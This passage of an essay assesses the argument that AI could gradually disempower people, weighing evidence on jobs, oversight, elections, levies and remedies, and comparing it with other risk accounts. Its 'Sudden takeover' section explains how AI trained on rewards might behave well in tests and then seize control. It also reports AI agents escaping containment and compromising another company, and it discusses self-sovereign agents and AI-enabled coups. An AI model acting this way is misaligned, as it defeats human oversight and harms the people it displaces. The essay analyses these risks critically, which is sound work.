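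Taken with the persuasion experiments, the results suggest that such punishment would work where people notice the manipulation. American voters became less keen on a chatbot that seemed to be pushing a view, but the people who talked to Hackenburg's AI systems mostly failed to notice false claims. Competition may therefore keep AI fairly honest about radios, which buyers can test for themselves, but do much less to keep it honest about candidates and news. This would be a problem for democracy even if AI never threatened anyone's job.

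### Young workers in jobs that AI can do

The clearest sign that AI is replacing people in the economy comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026 and ranked their occupations by how easily AI could do the tasks involved. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore report that young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others.

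These records show no sign of mass unemployment. Total employment at the same firms grew by 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Experienced workers in exposed jobs did about as well as those elsewhere. Firms mostly hired fewer young people and kept the staff they had.

AI probably caused part of the shortfall, but nobody knows how much. The shortfall is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do their tasks rather than to help with them, as one would expect if AI were the cause. It also grew from 15 to 19 per cent in the year to June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so expensive credit is not a good explanation. But the exposed occupations had begun to diverge from the others in some respects before ChatGPT. The shortfall shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national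 surveys. They call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

French data point in a similar direction. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent jobs a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people as other firms. When fewer people leave, firms have fewer posts to fill, so some of the fall in hiring may be unrelated to AI.

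The Canadian evidence is weaker. Statistics Canada found little sign that AI caused a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier study by the same agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that up to December 2025, employment generally grew whether or not a job was exposed to AI. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, while people already in those occupations lost or left their jobs about as often as anyone else. It measured the change from 2019, so part of the change may predate ChatGPT.

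It may be too early to see the full effect. In a survey of some 7,000 French firms, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions such as administration. These firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The French Treasury's (DG Trésor) *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) is more cautious, concluding that existing studies can't determine AI's total effect on employment because firms have not used it for long enough or on a large enough scale.

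One would expect gradual replacement to begin with slower hiring. Workers who lose their jobs can protest, and their colleagues may strike in support, but people who were never hired have no employer to strike against and may not know that AI was the reason. None of these studies follows the young people themselves, so they can't show whether those people ended up poorer. Some may have found work in the occupations that grew. The studies measure entry-level hiring in certain professions, and wages and employment would have to fall much more broadly to reduce people's influence over the economy.

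### Who still makes the decisions

EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* describes an April 2026 study in which a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked at more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. In the AI applications the group examined, workers spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less running processes by hand. The group found no consistent pattern in whether the work then required more or less skill.

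Software companies have gone further than most in automating their work, but people are still involved. Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer with strong reasons to automate programming, reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

It is unclear whether these people have much control. A clerk who approves 300 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each, and may just click "yes". In August 2026, Margaret Mitchell and two co-authors raised this concern about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to EconoTimes, they argued that users who have to approve one action after another may stop paying attention, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills supervisors need. This was an argument in a position paper, and the company study doesn't settle it, because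 it recorded how workers spent their time, not how many of the AI's mistakes they would catch.

A company could test whether its staff still catch an AI's errors by slipping a few bad recommendations in among the real ones and recording what share the staff reject. Airport security services already do something similar when they add images of fake weapons to luggage scans to see whether screeners notice. If the share of bad recommendations rejected fell year after year, people would be losing control even though a human still signed every decision.

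Such evidence is most needed in government, where, according to the argument, the most serious loss would occur. None of these studies measures who makes the decisions there. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write their speeches. This is a kind of delegation, but a politician who reads out an AI-written speech may have settled the policy long before. It would be useful to measure how often officials change what an AI system recommends on matters such as benefits, visas or budgets, and whether citizens who challenge a decision reach a person with the authority to reverse it. Governments could publish both figures without much difficulty, since they already keep records of decisions and appeals.

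### What to measure next

Studies like these can detect early on that people are being replaced or are delegating decisions, but they can't show that anyone has lost influence for good. Most of the obvious statistics measure AI use, which can't show this on its own either. According to EconoTimes, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of economic output, its part in major company decisions, the amount of cultural content it produces, and its use in policy and law. They don't say what levels should cause alarm, and it would be hard to do so. AI's share of output would be the same in a country where it did 90 per cent of the work and voters lived well on the taxes as in one where it did as much and voters had lost everything.

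Influence is easiest to see when people try to change something that others would rather leave alone, so better measurements would record such attempts and their results.

| Where | Evidence for gradual disempowerment | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | The shortfall spreads from young workers to experienced ones, and wages make up a shrinking share of all income | Young people who can't get exposed jobs find others at similar pay |
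| Companies | Staff miss more and more planted errors, and firms that overrule their AI lose business | Staff catch the errors, and overruling the AI costs little |
| Culture | Small shifts in opinion add up over several years and across many topics | The shifts fade, or people abandon chatbots that push a view |
| Government | Voters repeatedly choose limits or taxes on AI, and nothing changes | Voters choose such measures, governments enforce them, and they work |

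No single row would settle the matter. For example, wages could shrink as a share of income while voters stayed firmly in charge, and governments ignored voters long before AI. The case for gradual disempowerment would be much stronger if several of these measures worsened together, especially if a decline in one seemed to cause a decline in another, as Kulveit and colleagues predict. The case would be much weaker if jobs disappeared but voters responded by winning a generous share of AI income.

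Permanence is the hardest part to test, but organisations can at least check whether they could still work without AI. A tax office could turn off its AI systems for a week each year and record how much work it got done. An unplanned outage, such as those of November 2026, provides the same information. If an office took a day to recover its old routines in 2027 and a month in 2032, it would be losing the ability to stop relying on AI. Even an office that couldn't manage at all might rebuild its skills later, if it had the money and could find people to train. A bad result would therefore show that reversal had become expensive, not impossible.

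Some of this work has to start soon. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of a persuasive chatbot by comparing people who used it with people who used an ordinary one. To measure the effect of relying on AI at all, researchers need a comparison group of people, firms and government offices that don't yet rely on it, and there are fewer of these every year.

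## Whether competition makes the outcome unavoidable

Firms that don't use AI are becoming rarer, partly because they risk losing business to firms that do. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to push people out of almost every important role. Checking an AI's decisions makes a company slower than rivals that skip the checks. Training an engineer takes years, while running another copy of an AI system takes only computing power. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social contributions for people, and few laws impose similar costs on AI. Once young people expect AI to take over a kind of work, fewer of them train for it, so even companies that would prefer to hire people may not find any. Governments are under similar pressure, because a country that keeps people in charge of its army and economic planning may fall behind one that doesn't.

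### Two firms and a levy

A small invented game makes this argument easier to check. Two firms, A and B, each choose whether to keep people in charge of their decisions or delegate them to AI. If both keep people in charge, they earn 10 each. If only one delegates, it takes customers from the other and earns 14, while the other earns 4. If both delegate, neither gains customers from the other, and a price war reduces their earnings to 6 each.

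A firm earns more by delegating, whatever the other firm does. If its rival keeps people in charge, it earns 14 by delegating and 10 by not delegating. If its rival delegates, it earns 6 by delegating and 4 by not delegating. Both firms therefore delegate and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept people in charge. If only one firm then went back to relying on people, its earnings would fall from 6 to 4.

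Now suppose a government charges a levy of 5 on any firm that delegates. In each pair below, A's earnings come first.

| What the firms do | No levy | Levy on both firms | Levy on A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep people in charge | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only A delegates | 14, 4 | 9, 4 | 9, 4 |
| Only B delegates | 4, 14 | 4, 9 | 4, 14 |
| Both delegate | 6, 6 | 1, 1 | 1, 6 |
| **Result** | Both delegate | Both keep people in charge | Only B delegates |

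With a levy on both firms, keeping people in charge always pays better (10 against 9 if the other firm does the same, 4 against 1 if it delegates). Both firms therefore keep people in charge, and neither pays the levy. Any levy above 4 has this effect. A levy of 3 is too low, because a firm could still earn 11 by being the only one to delegate. The game supports the claim that the outcome is unavoidable only in the weak sense, since no firm can stop the process alone but a rule that binds both firms can.

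The firms might keep people in charge without a levy if they expect to compete for many years. Each could promise to do so for as long as the other does. Breaking the promise earns a firm 4 more in the first year and 4 less in every later year, so it pays to keep the promise if next year's money matters at least half as much as this year's. Two firms that watch each other closely could probably sustain this arrangement, but thousands of firms could not, especially if any start-up can enter the market with AI from its first day.

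But the game assumes that the firms suffer when they both delegate. If both delegating earned them 12 each instead of 6, they would prefer it to keeping people in charge, and the losers would be workers and citizens, who aren't in the game. The firms would then fight the levy, and its fate would depend on politics. This version is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

A levy also has to rise as the technology improves. If better AI raised the earnings of a firm that delegates alone from 14 to 20, a levy of 5 would leave it with 15, and a firm would again gain by delegating alone.

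### Who could charge the levy

No authority can tax firms worldwide. If only A's country charges the levy, A keeps people in charge and earns 4, rather than the 6 it would earn with no levy anywhere. A country with a large market could also charge foreign firms that sell there, as the European Union does for the carbon emitted in making imported steel and cement. This would protect its firms at home but not in export markets. It would not reduce military competition, because armies don't compete for sales.

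An agreement among a few governments is more realistic, since only a few companies can build the most capable systems. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group that forecasts AI development, thinks the US government could, with essentially no further preparation, require American companies to pace their work. China would probably have to agree too. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the group that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China.

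Governments would find it harder to enforce limits on replacing people with AI than limits on developing it. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, which inspectors can find. Delegation to AI happens in millions of offices, and any of them can get around a rule requiring human approval by paying someone to approve whatever the AI decides.

*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Staff of rival companies also signed a petition for tools to pace AI development, which Anthropic endorsed, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. We would expect this of firms in the first version of the game, where everyone gains from a rule that binds everyone. President Trump replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy"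 against AI and that whoever wins AI wins. The government best placed to impose such a rule therefore saw itself as a competitor in a larger game against China. The companies had also asked only for slower development, which would give people more time to prepare but would not make replacing them less profitable.

### Would people stand by?

The game has no voters, strikers or rioters. In August 2026 Jedlička made much the same complaint about the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh, arguing that they lack feedback that checks the danger. Strikes, boycotts, new laws and revolts can provide such feedback in a society, much as a thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets too warm.

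Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines from 1830. The authorities crushed both movements. The Luddites failed to keep the machines out, but after the Swing Riots many farmers were slow to bring threshing machines back. He adds that the people AI displaces are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were. Hollywood's writers have gone on strike partly over AI and demanded rules to protect their work.

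People also react to events they expect. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If people believe that AI will soon make them powerless, they may restrict it while they still can. Jedlička calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity", a break in how society behaves that is caused by expecting an AI breakthrough rather than by the breakthrough itself.

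Jedlička also objects to the claim that disempowerment would be global. Countries start with different laws and institutions, and early choices can be hard to reverse. Britain set the width of its railway tracks by an act of Parliament in 1846, after companies had built incompatible lines. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party has much tighter control over China's economy. He therefore expects AI to spread at several speeds and along different paths. This is reasonable for the next decade or two, but competition is supposed to wear such differences away, and he doesn't explain what would stop it.

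He also expects reactions other than resistance. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry would have reason to defend it, and people who have grown attached to AI companions might too. He imagines these "AI-loyalists" in conflict with "anti-AI radicals" and doesn't predict who would win.

Kulveit and colleagues had answered part of the criticism in advance. They argued that people might not manage to notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, because AI's growing economic power would also shape politics and culture. The tobacco industry used its money to influence both for decades. Using one institution to correct another can also create a new dependence. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, for example, it gains economic power over them just as it stops needing their taxes.

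The tobacco example supports both sides. The industry delayed regulation for a long time but eventually lost, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to less than 12 per cent. Its opponents could wait because cigarettes didn't take away their jobs or votes. Opponents of AI might not have that long. AI companies would not need to win the argument if they could delay regulation for thirty years and people lost most of their leverage within twenty.

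Jedlička is right that resistance belongs in the scenarios, and its absence is a good reason to doubt any forecast that people will simply slide into powerlessness. But he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He accepts that a failed uprising could entrench the people it was aimed at, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. Kulveit and colleagues also think intervention is still possible, so neither side holds that the outcome is unavoidable in the strong sense. They disagree mostly about whether people would act while employers, armies and governments still needed them.

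### Voters and campaign money in 2026

In the United States, people began to resist AI well before it had replaced most of them. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report that Merchant (2026) quotes in *A generative election*.

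The AI industry tried to influence the elections, as Kulveit and colleagues would have predicted. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, reports that it entered three competitive general-election races and lost them all. It most heavily backed Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Campaign groups that want stronger safeguards did better, although most of the Republicans they backed also lost.

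This result is weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument than it seems. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives, and all three of the industry's losing candidates were Republicans, who might have lost anyway. By Gage's figures, industry groups also spent less than groups that want stricter rules, $27.9 million against $44.4 million. Anthropic, itself a leading AI company, gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind the largest pro-safety network. Because the industry was divided, the elections didn't test whether voters could defeat a united one.

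Money also did not reliably decide races for either side. In a June primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI law, and the pro-safety network spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

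It is also unclear how much voters cared. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a poll in which fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent called AI or data centres a crucial or major factor. The two figures are compatible, since the first poll asked people to name a single issue and the second asked about AI specifically. They suggest that dislike of AI is broad but not yet many people's main concern, though mass unemployment could easily change that.

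The votes on data centres may matter more to gradual disempowerment than the races for Congress. A ban on data centres works a little like the levy in the game, because scarcer computing makes AI more expensive compared with people. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity, as Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. But companies can build elsewhere, and after the vote Elon Musk said that data centres in space were looking "pretty appealing right now".

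Hashim thinks the election results made a strong federal law much more likely. But the Democrats might hold only 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump would still have to sign the bill. The Democrats may also fail to agree on a bill. Irwin, Hashim and Ford expect the party to split because many different kinds of Democrat won (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026). Some states may act before Congress does. California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

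The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, Reason, November 2026). It has not become law, and Casar has since called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

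The bill is good evidence for Jedlička's point that people act on what they expect, since its sponsors want to ban something that doesn't exist yet. But a ban on superintelligence could leave companies free to replace most workers with less capable systems. Opponents of AI have so far put more effort into stopping data centres and dangerous models than into keeping people in charge of firms and ministries, which is what the gradual argument is about.

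### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has tested what one company can do alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

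The AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay and forecast that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Such a small effect is plausible because the other companies continue their work and Anthropic continues smaller-scale research. If every leading company had stopped for six weeks, the effect would probably have been much closer to six weeks.

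The estimate supports the claim that no company can stop the process alone, but it leaves out the delay's main purpose, which was to make one model safer. The delay also doesn't fit the game perfectly, because Anthropic gave up time when no rule required it to. Companies evidently have some room to act on other motives, at least when doing so sets them back a few weeks.

Amodei has also proposed rules that would bind Anthropic's rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles, including outside evaluators within AI companies and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a limit would work like the levy in the game, because a company would no longer fall behind by going slowly.

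### Remedies and their weaknesses

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest several partial remedies, beginning with better measurement of human influence. Researchers could track AI's role in companies, culture and lobbying, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand.

Measuring human control would help a government decide who should pay a levy, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to keep people in charge. The measurements may also become unreliable once money depends on them. If a firm owed less tax for every decision that a person approved, it could hire people to approve everything. The figures would then show strong human control where there was none, which is worse than having no figures.

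Governments could also directly limit or tax the replacement of people with AI. They could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's ownership of assets, or tax income from AI progressively and spend some of the money on human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. Companies will try harder to get around a rule the more it cuts their profits, and countries that refuse to adopt it may end up with the strongest economies.

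A tax on AI also has two conflicting purposes. A tax high enough to stop firms from replacing people raises no money, as in the game. If the tax raises a great deal of money, firms are still replacing people, and the government has come to depend on AI for its revenue, much as Drago and Laine's oil states depend on oil. A government could combine a high levy on delegating certain decisions with a moderate tax on everything else, but it would have to decide in advance which decisions people should keep.

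Strengthening institutions is meant to help people compete rather than hold AI back. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They would also require AI systems used in fields such as law and science to produce work that people can understand. This would preserve human judgement but slow those fields down, so it would need the same protection against competitors as any other form of oversight. The problem with giving voters more direct power is that a more responsive government would also carry out more faithfully any wishes that AI systems had already shaped.

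Andrew Critch, whose scenario ends in a machine economy that doesn't need people, would rather strengthen businesses that serve people. Companies in healthcare, farming, education and entertainment have little to offer machines, so they have a financial interest in keeping people alive and well off. Critch wants them to become rich enough to lobby for humanity as a special interest group. He co-founded a healthcare company for this reason.

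The plan uses competition and lobbying to protect people instead of trying to suppress them. But a hospital needs patients who can pay, and if wages collapsed it would depend on the state like everyone else. Its owners could also replace all the staff with AI and still count as serving people. And the industries that serve people might soon be too small to matter. If they started with 90 per cent of the economy and grew by 3 per cent a year while the machine economy grew by 30 per cent, their share would fall to 50 per cent in less than ten years and to about 8 per cent in twenty.

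A group with a small share of the economy can still have considerable influence. Farming produces less than 2 per cent of the European Union's output, yet farmers receive roughly a third of its budget. They can vote, block roads with tractors, and draw on public concern about food. Critics have asked Critch how people could sustain this kind of influence without economic, political or military power. He agrees that they couldn't, and says people must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. His plan therefore depends on building up these industries while their customers still have wages and votes.

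## How slow catastrophe compares with other accounts of AI risk

Critch's plan would take years to work, and people may not have that long. Many researchers who fear AI expect a faster catastrophe to come first. AI systems might seize control, someone might use one to make a weapon, or a few people might use AI to take power. Others think all these accounts underestimate how slowly organisations change.

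Sienicki and Sienicki set out the steps each path needs. A catastrophe begins with a dangerous use or behaviour of AI that does real damage. The damage spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and civilization suffers a disaster. The disaster becomes existential only if people then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Permanent disempowerment can take fewer steps. People hand important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence, and then lose any realistic way of getting it back.

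The path with fewer steps isn't necessarily more likely, because the number of steps depends on how one divides the process. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, there would be a 12.5 per cent chance of all three steps to disempowerment happening, and a 1.6 per cent chance of all six steps from a dangerous use of AI to an existential outcome. But losing every realistic way back could be counted as several steps, since people would have to lose elections, courts, strikes and revolts as means of regaining influence. The lists are more useful for finding places where people could interrupt a process than for estimating how likely it is.

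### Sudden takeover

In the usual explanation of how AI systems could seize control, developers train a system by rewarding results that look good to them. The system ends up pursuing something slightly different from what they wanted, such as high scores. It behaves well in tests because developers retrain systems that fail. They therefore give it more freedom, until it can achieve its own goals better by taking control from people than by cooperating with them.

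Such a system need not hate anyone, because money, computers and freedom from interruption are useful for many goals. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this doesn't mean every capable AI would seek them. The system would also have to act on its own for long periods, have access to things that matter, and plan well enough to get past the people trying to stop it.

Some of the early steps have already happened. In August 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

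The incident is good evidence that AI agents can get out of a test environment and damage another company's systems, but not that people would fail to stop them, since OpenAI did intervene. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts think incidents like this call for tighter oversight, not panic. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on risk, goes further and calls the extinction arguments "sci-fi". He is right that the later steps of a takeover remain speculative, since nobody has observed them, but waiting to see them before acting would mean waiting for a takeover to happen.

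### Misuse

In misuse, the AI obeys a user who wants to hurt people. Chin describes a short, direct path for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, in which a capable model helps someone make a weapon, the person uses it, and many people die. Better alignment with users' wishes would not prevent this, because a perfectly obedient system would help a murderer as readily as a doctor. Chin's remedies include checking who the customers are, watching for malicious requests, and protecting models from theft.

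Engineered diseases are the most discussed example. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a report by the research organisation RAND in which people release new pathogens in several places at once. RAND expected people to plan and carry out such an attack, with AI helping to design the pathogen. It was less worried about nuclear war because strict safeguards currently prevent AI from triggering a nuclear launch, though this could change if governments included AI in launch decisions.

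Companies can't always tell an attacker from a scientist. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with research that would make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The same research could have contributed to vaccines and treatments.

A pandemic could kill far more quickly than gradual disempowerment, but nobody could overlook it, and most governments would have every reason to fight it. Humanity would also be more likely to recover. A disease that killed 90 per cent of people would leave about 800 million, roughly as many as lived in 1750. The survivors would still control what remained, and would have books, tools and land. Misuse could end humanity's prospects only if an attack killed nearly everyone or destroyed something that survivors could not replace.

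### Seizure of power by a few people

AI that does exactly what its owners want could also help them take power from everyone else. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that the fear of machines escaping control distracts people from the older problem of who controls the powerful.

Carvalho's scenario begins with governments desperate for growth and afraid of falling behind their rivals. They exempt AI companies from many of the rules other firms must follow. The companies use this advantage to buy up energy, transport and other industries, and then merge into the security services of the United States and China. The companies could then punish a country by cutting off its AI. As in the gradual account, rulers and owners who no longer needed people would have little reason to pay for schools or a basic income.

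Carvalho adds that people might become less capable as AI improves, a possibility most forecasts leave out. Students would have less reason to learn difficult skills and fewer successful adults to imitate. AI could then overtake people partly because people were becoming less capable. Output soars in the wage models, but Carvalho thinks it could shrink dramatically. He presents all this as a tail risk, an extreme outcome that he considers possible but unlikely.

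The economist and Nobel laureate Roger Myerson bases a similar worry on the history of office work. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026), he divides workers into networkers, who could work from home during the COVID-19 pandemic, and caretakers, who had to look after things in person. Motors replaced muscles in the nineteenth century, but the telegraph and telephone made human judgement more useful because they let people direct distant operations. The number of networkers grew enormously, and Myerson thinks this large, literate middle class may have helped democracy to spread. AI can replace the networkers, so fewer people could direct larger organisations.

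Myerson wants to strengthen the local foundations of political institutions, and suggests that if people don't want a society with less human intelligence, they might tax AI and use the money to subsidise education. Local government is a sensible place to start, because a mayor with a budget and staff can oppose a president much more effectively than an isolated citizen. But a president who commands automated police may not have to listen to mayors, and local governments can become as dependent on AI as national ones.

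Carvalho puts more weight on competition policy, or preventing a few firms from dominating the market. This part of his case depends on leading AI companies being hard to catch up with. If rivals can build or copy a nearly equal system cheaply, the leaders can't cut anyone off for long. His other two arguments, about rulers who no longer need people and people who stop learning, don't require any firm to dominate.

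A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be what Ord calls a "world in chains". Its victims would know whom to oppose, and the ruler could choose to treat them well. In the gradual account, by contrast, even the people in power may be unable to change course.

### Organisations that change slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the systems can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will soon remake society and the defence of the status quo.

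Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, and nine of those years are spent on trials, approval and training doctors. An AI that did the remaining year's work in an afternoon would shorten the process by only about a tenth. Saving more time would require hospitals and regulators to change how they work, and AI can't settle by itself what evidence of safety a society should demand.

This argument supports "slow" but counts against "unavoidable". If organisations adopt AI over decades, people have more chances to notice harm and correct it. Kapoor and colleagues want to use that time to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

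Slow adoption doesn't refute gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to hand over their work one decision at a time, and an organisation could take twenty years to adopt AI and still end up unable to function without it. The main disagreement is about what people will do with those years. The delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe also protect people less from a takeover or an engineered disease, because an escaped AI system or a terrorist doesn't need a regulator's approval.

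### Where the accounts overlap

The table lists gradual disempowerment and the accumulation of small harms that Kasirzadeh describes as separate kinds of slow catastrophe. The entries on recovery are rough judgements, since none of these events has happened.

| Account | Cause | Speed | Must the AI have wrong goals? | Warning signs | Chance of recovery | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
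| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces people, and institutions stop depending on them | Years or decades | No | Wages shrink as a share of income, and votes stop changing policy | Good at first, poor once people have no leverage | Protect people's influence while they still have it |
| Collapse after many small harms | AI harms weaken society until a shock breaks it | Years of decline, then days or weeks | No | Failures spread further and take longer to repair | Fairly good, unless something prevents rebuilding everywhere | Spare capacity, backups and monitoring |
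| Sudden takeover | AI systems pursue their own goals and shut people out | Perhaps days or months | Yes | Agents escape controls or deceive their testers | Very poor | Alignment, monitoring and slower development |
| Misuse | Someone uses AI to cause mass harm | Weeks or months | No | People ask AI for help with weapons | Fairly good if enough people survive | Limits on access, and defences such as vaccines |
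| Seizure of power | A few people control the AI that replaces soldiers and officials | A sudden coup, or years of growing control | No | A few people gain command of automated forces or essential industries | Poor if the rulers need nobody's cooperation | Competition policy and independent institutions |
| Organisations set the pace | AI transforms society only as fast as people adapt | Years or decades | No | Organisations adopt AI faster than they learn to oversee it | Good | Institutional reform and resilience |

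Only sudden takeover requires AI with the wrong goals. Solving alignment would therefore remove that danger but not the others, and it could make a coup easier by giving its leaders AI soldiers that never refuse an order.

Growing dependence on AI would make a coup easier. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to obey, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all ten obey is about 11 per cent. If AI systems that always follow orders replace eight of them, only two people are left who might refuse, and the chance rises to 64 per cent, even though the plotters have no more support than before. Each replacement may have been a reasonable way to save money, years before anyone planned a coup.

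The same dependence could help an AI system take over, because a system that already ran a country's power grid, payments and weapons would not have to break into them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and once led an alignment-testing team at Anthropic, thinks this combination is the most likely future. He told Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that he expected gradual disempowerment to progress some way before alignment failed or something took over much faster.

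Duvenaud also describes a path from unemployment to repression. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had no work, they would have time to block roads and organise protests every day, and AI could help them do it. He thinks governments would feel they had to restrict protest, and would no longer need to let people move freely to get to work. A slow economic change could then lead a government to seize power without having planned to. The resistance Jedlička expects could therefore provoke a crackdown, though Duvenaud doesn't show that governments would win.

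Some AI systems might gain power without a human ally or an attack. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. They could begin by escaping, as in accounts of sudden takeover, and then compete for land and electricity like the companies in the gradual account.

The dangers overlap, so one measure can reduce several of them. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. They argue that a slower pace would reduce the risks of loss of control, concentrated power and mass job losses.

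Other measures reduce one risk and increase another. Breaking up a dominant AI company makes it harder for that company to seize power, but the added competition increases the pressure to cut safety work and replace people. Publishing a model lets small firms compete with large ones, but also gives it to anyone who wants to misuse it. An international authority could slow the race, but a dictator would be tempted to capture it.

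Kasirzadeh sees another overlap, between researchers who study present harms, such as surveillance and disinformation, and those who study extinction. The two groups often compete for attention, but if present harms can accumulate into an existential catastrophe, both are working on the same problem. This is a good reason for them to cooperate, but it only partly reconciles them. A rule against biased hiring software might make society a little more resilient yet do nothing about an engineered disease, so researchers with limited money would still have to choose which to work on.

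### Does "slow" still fit?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

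Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. If the trend continued, 27 hours would become 270 (nearly seven working weeks) by November 2027 and 2,700 (more than a year of full-time work) a year later.

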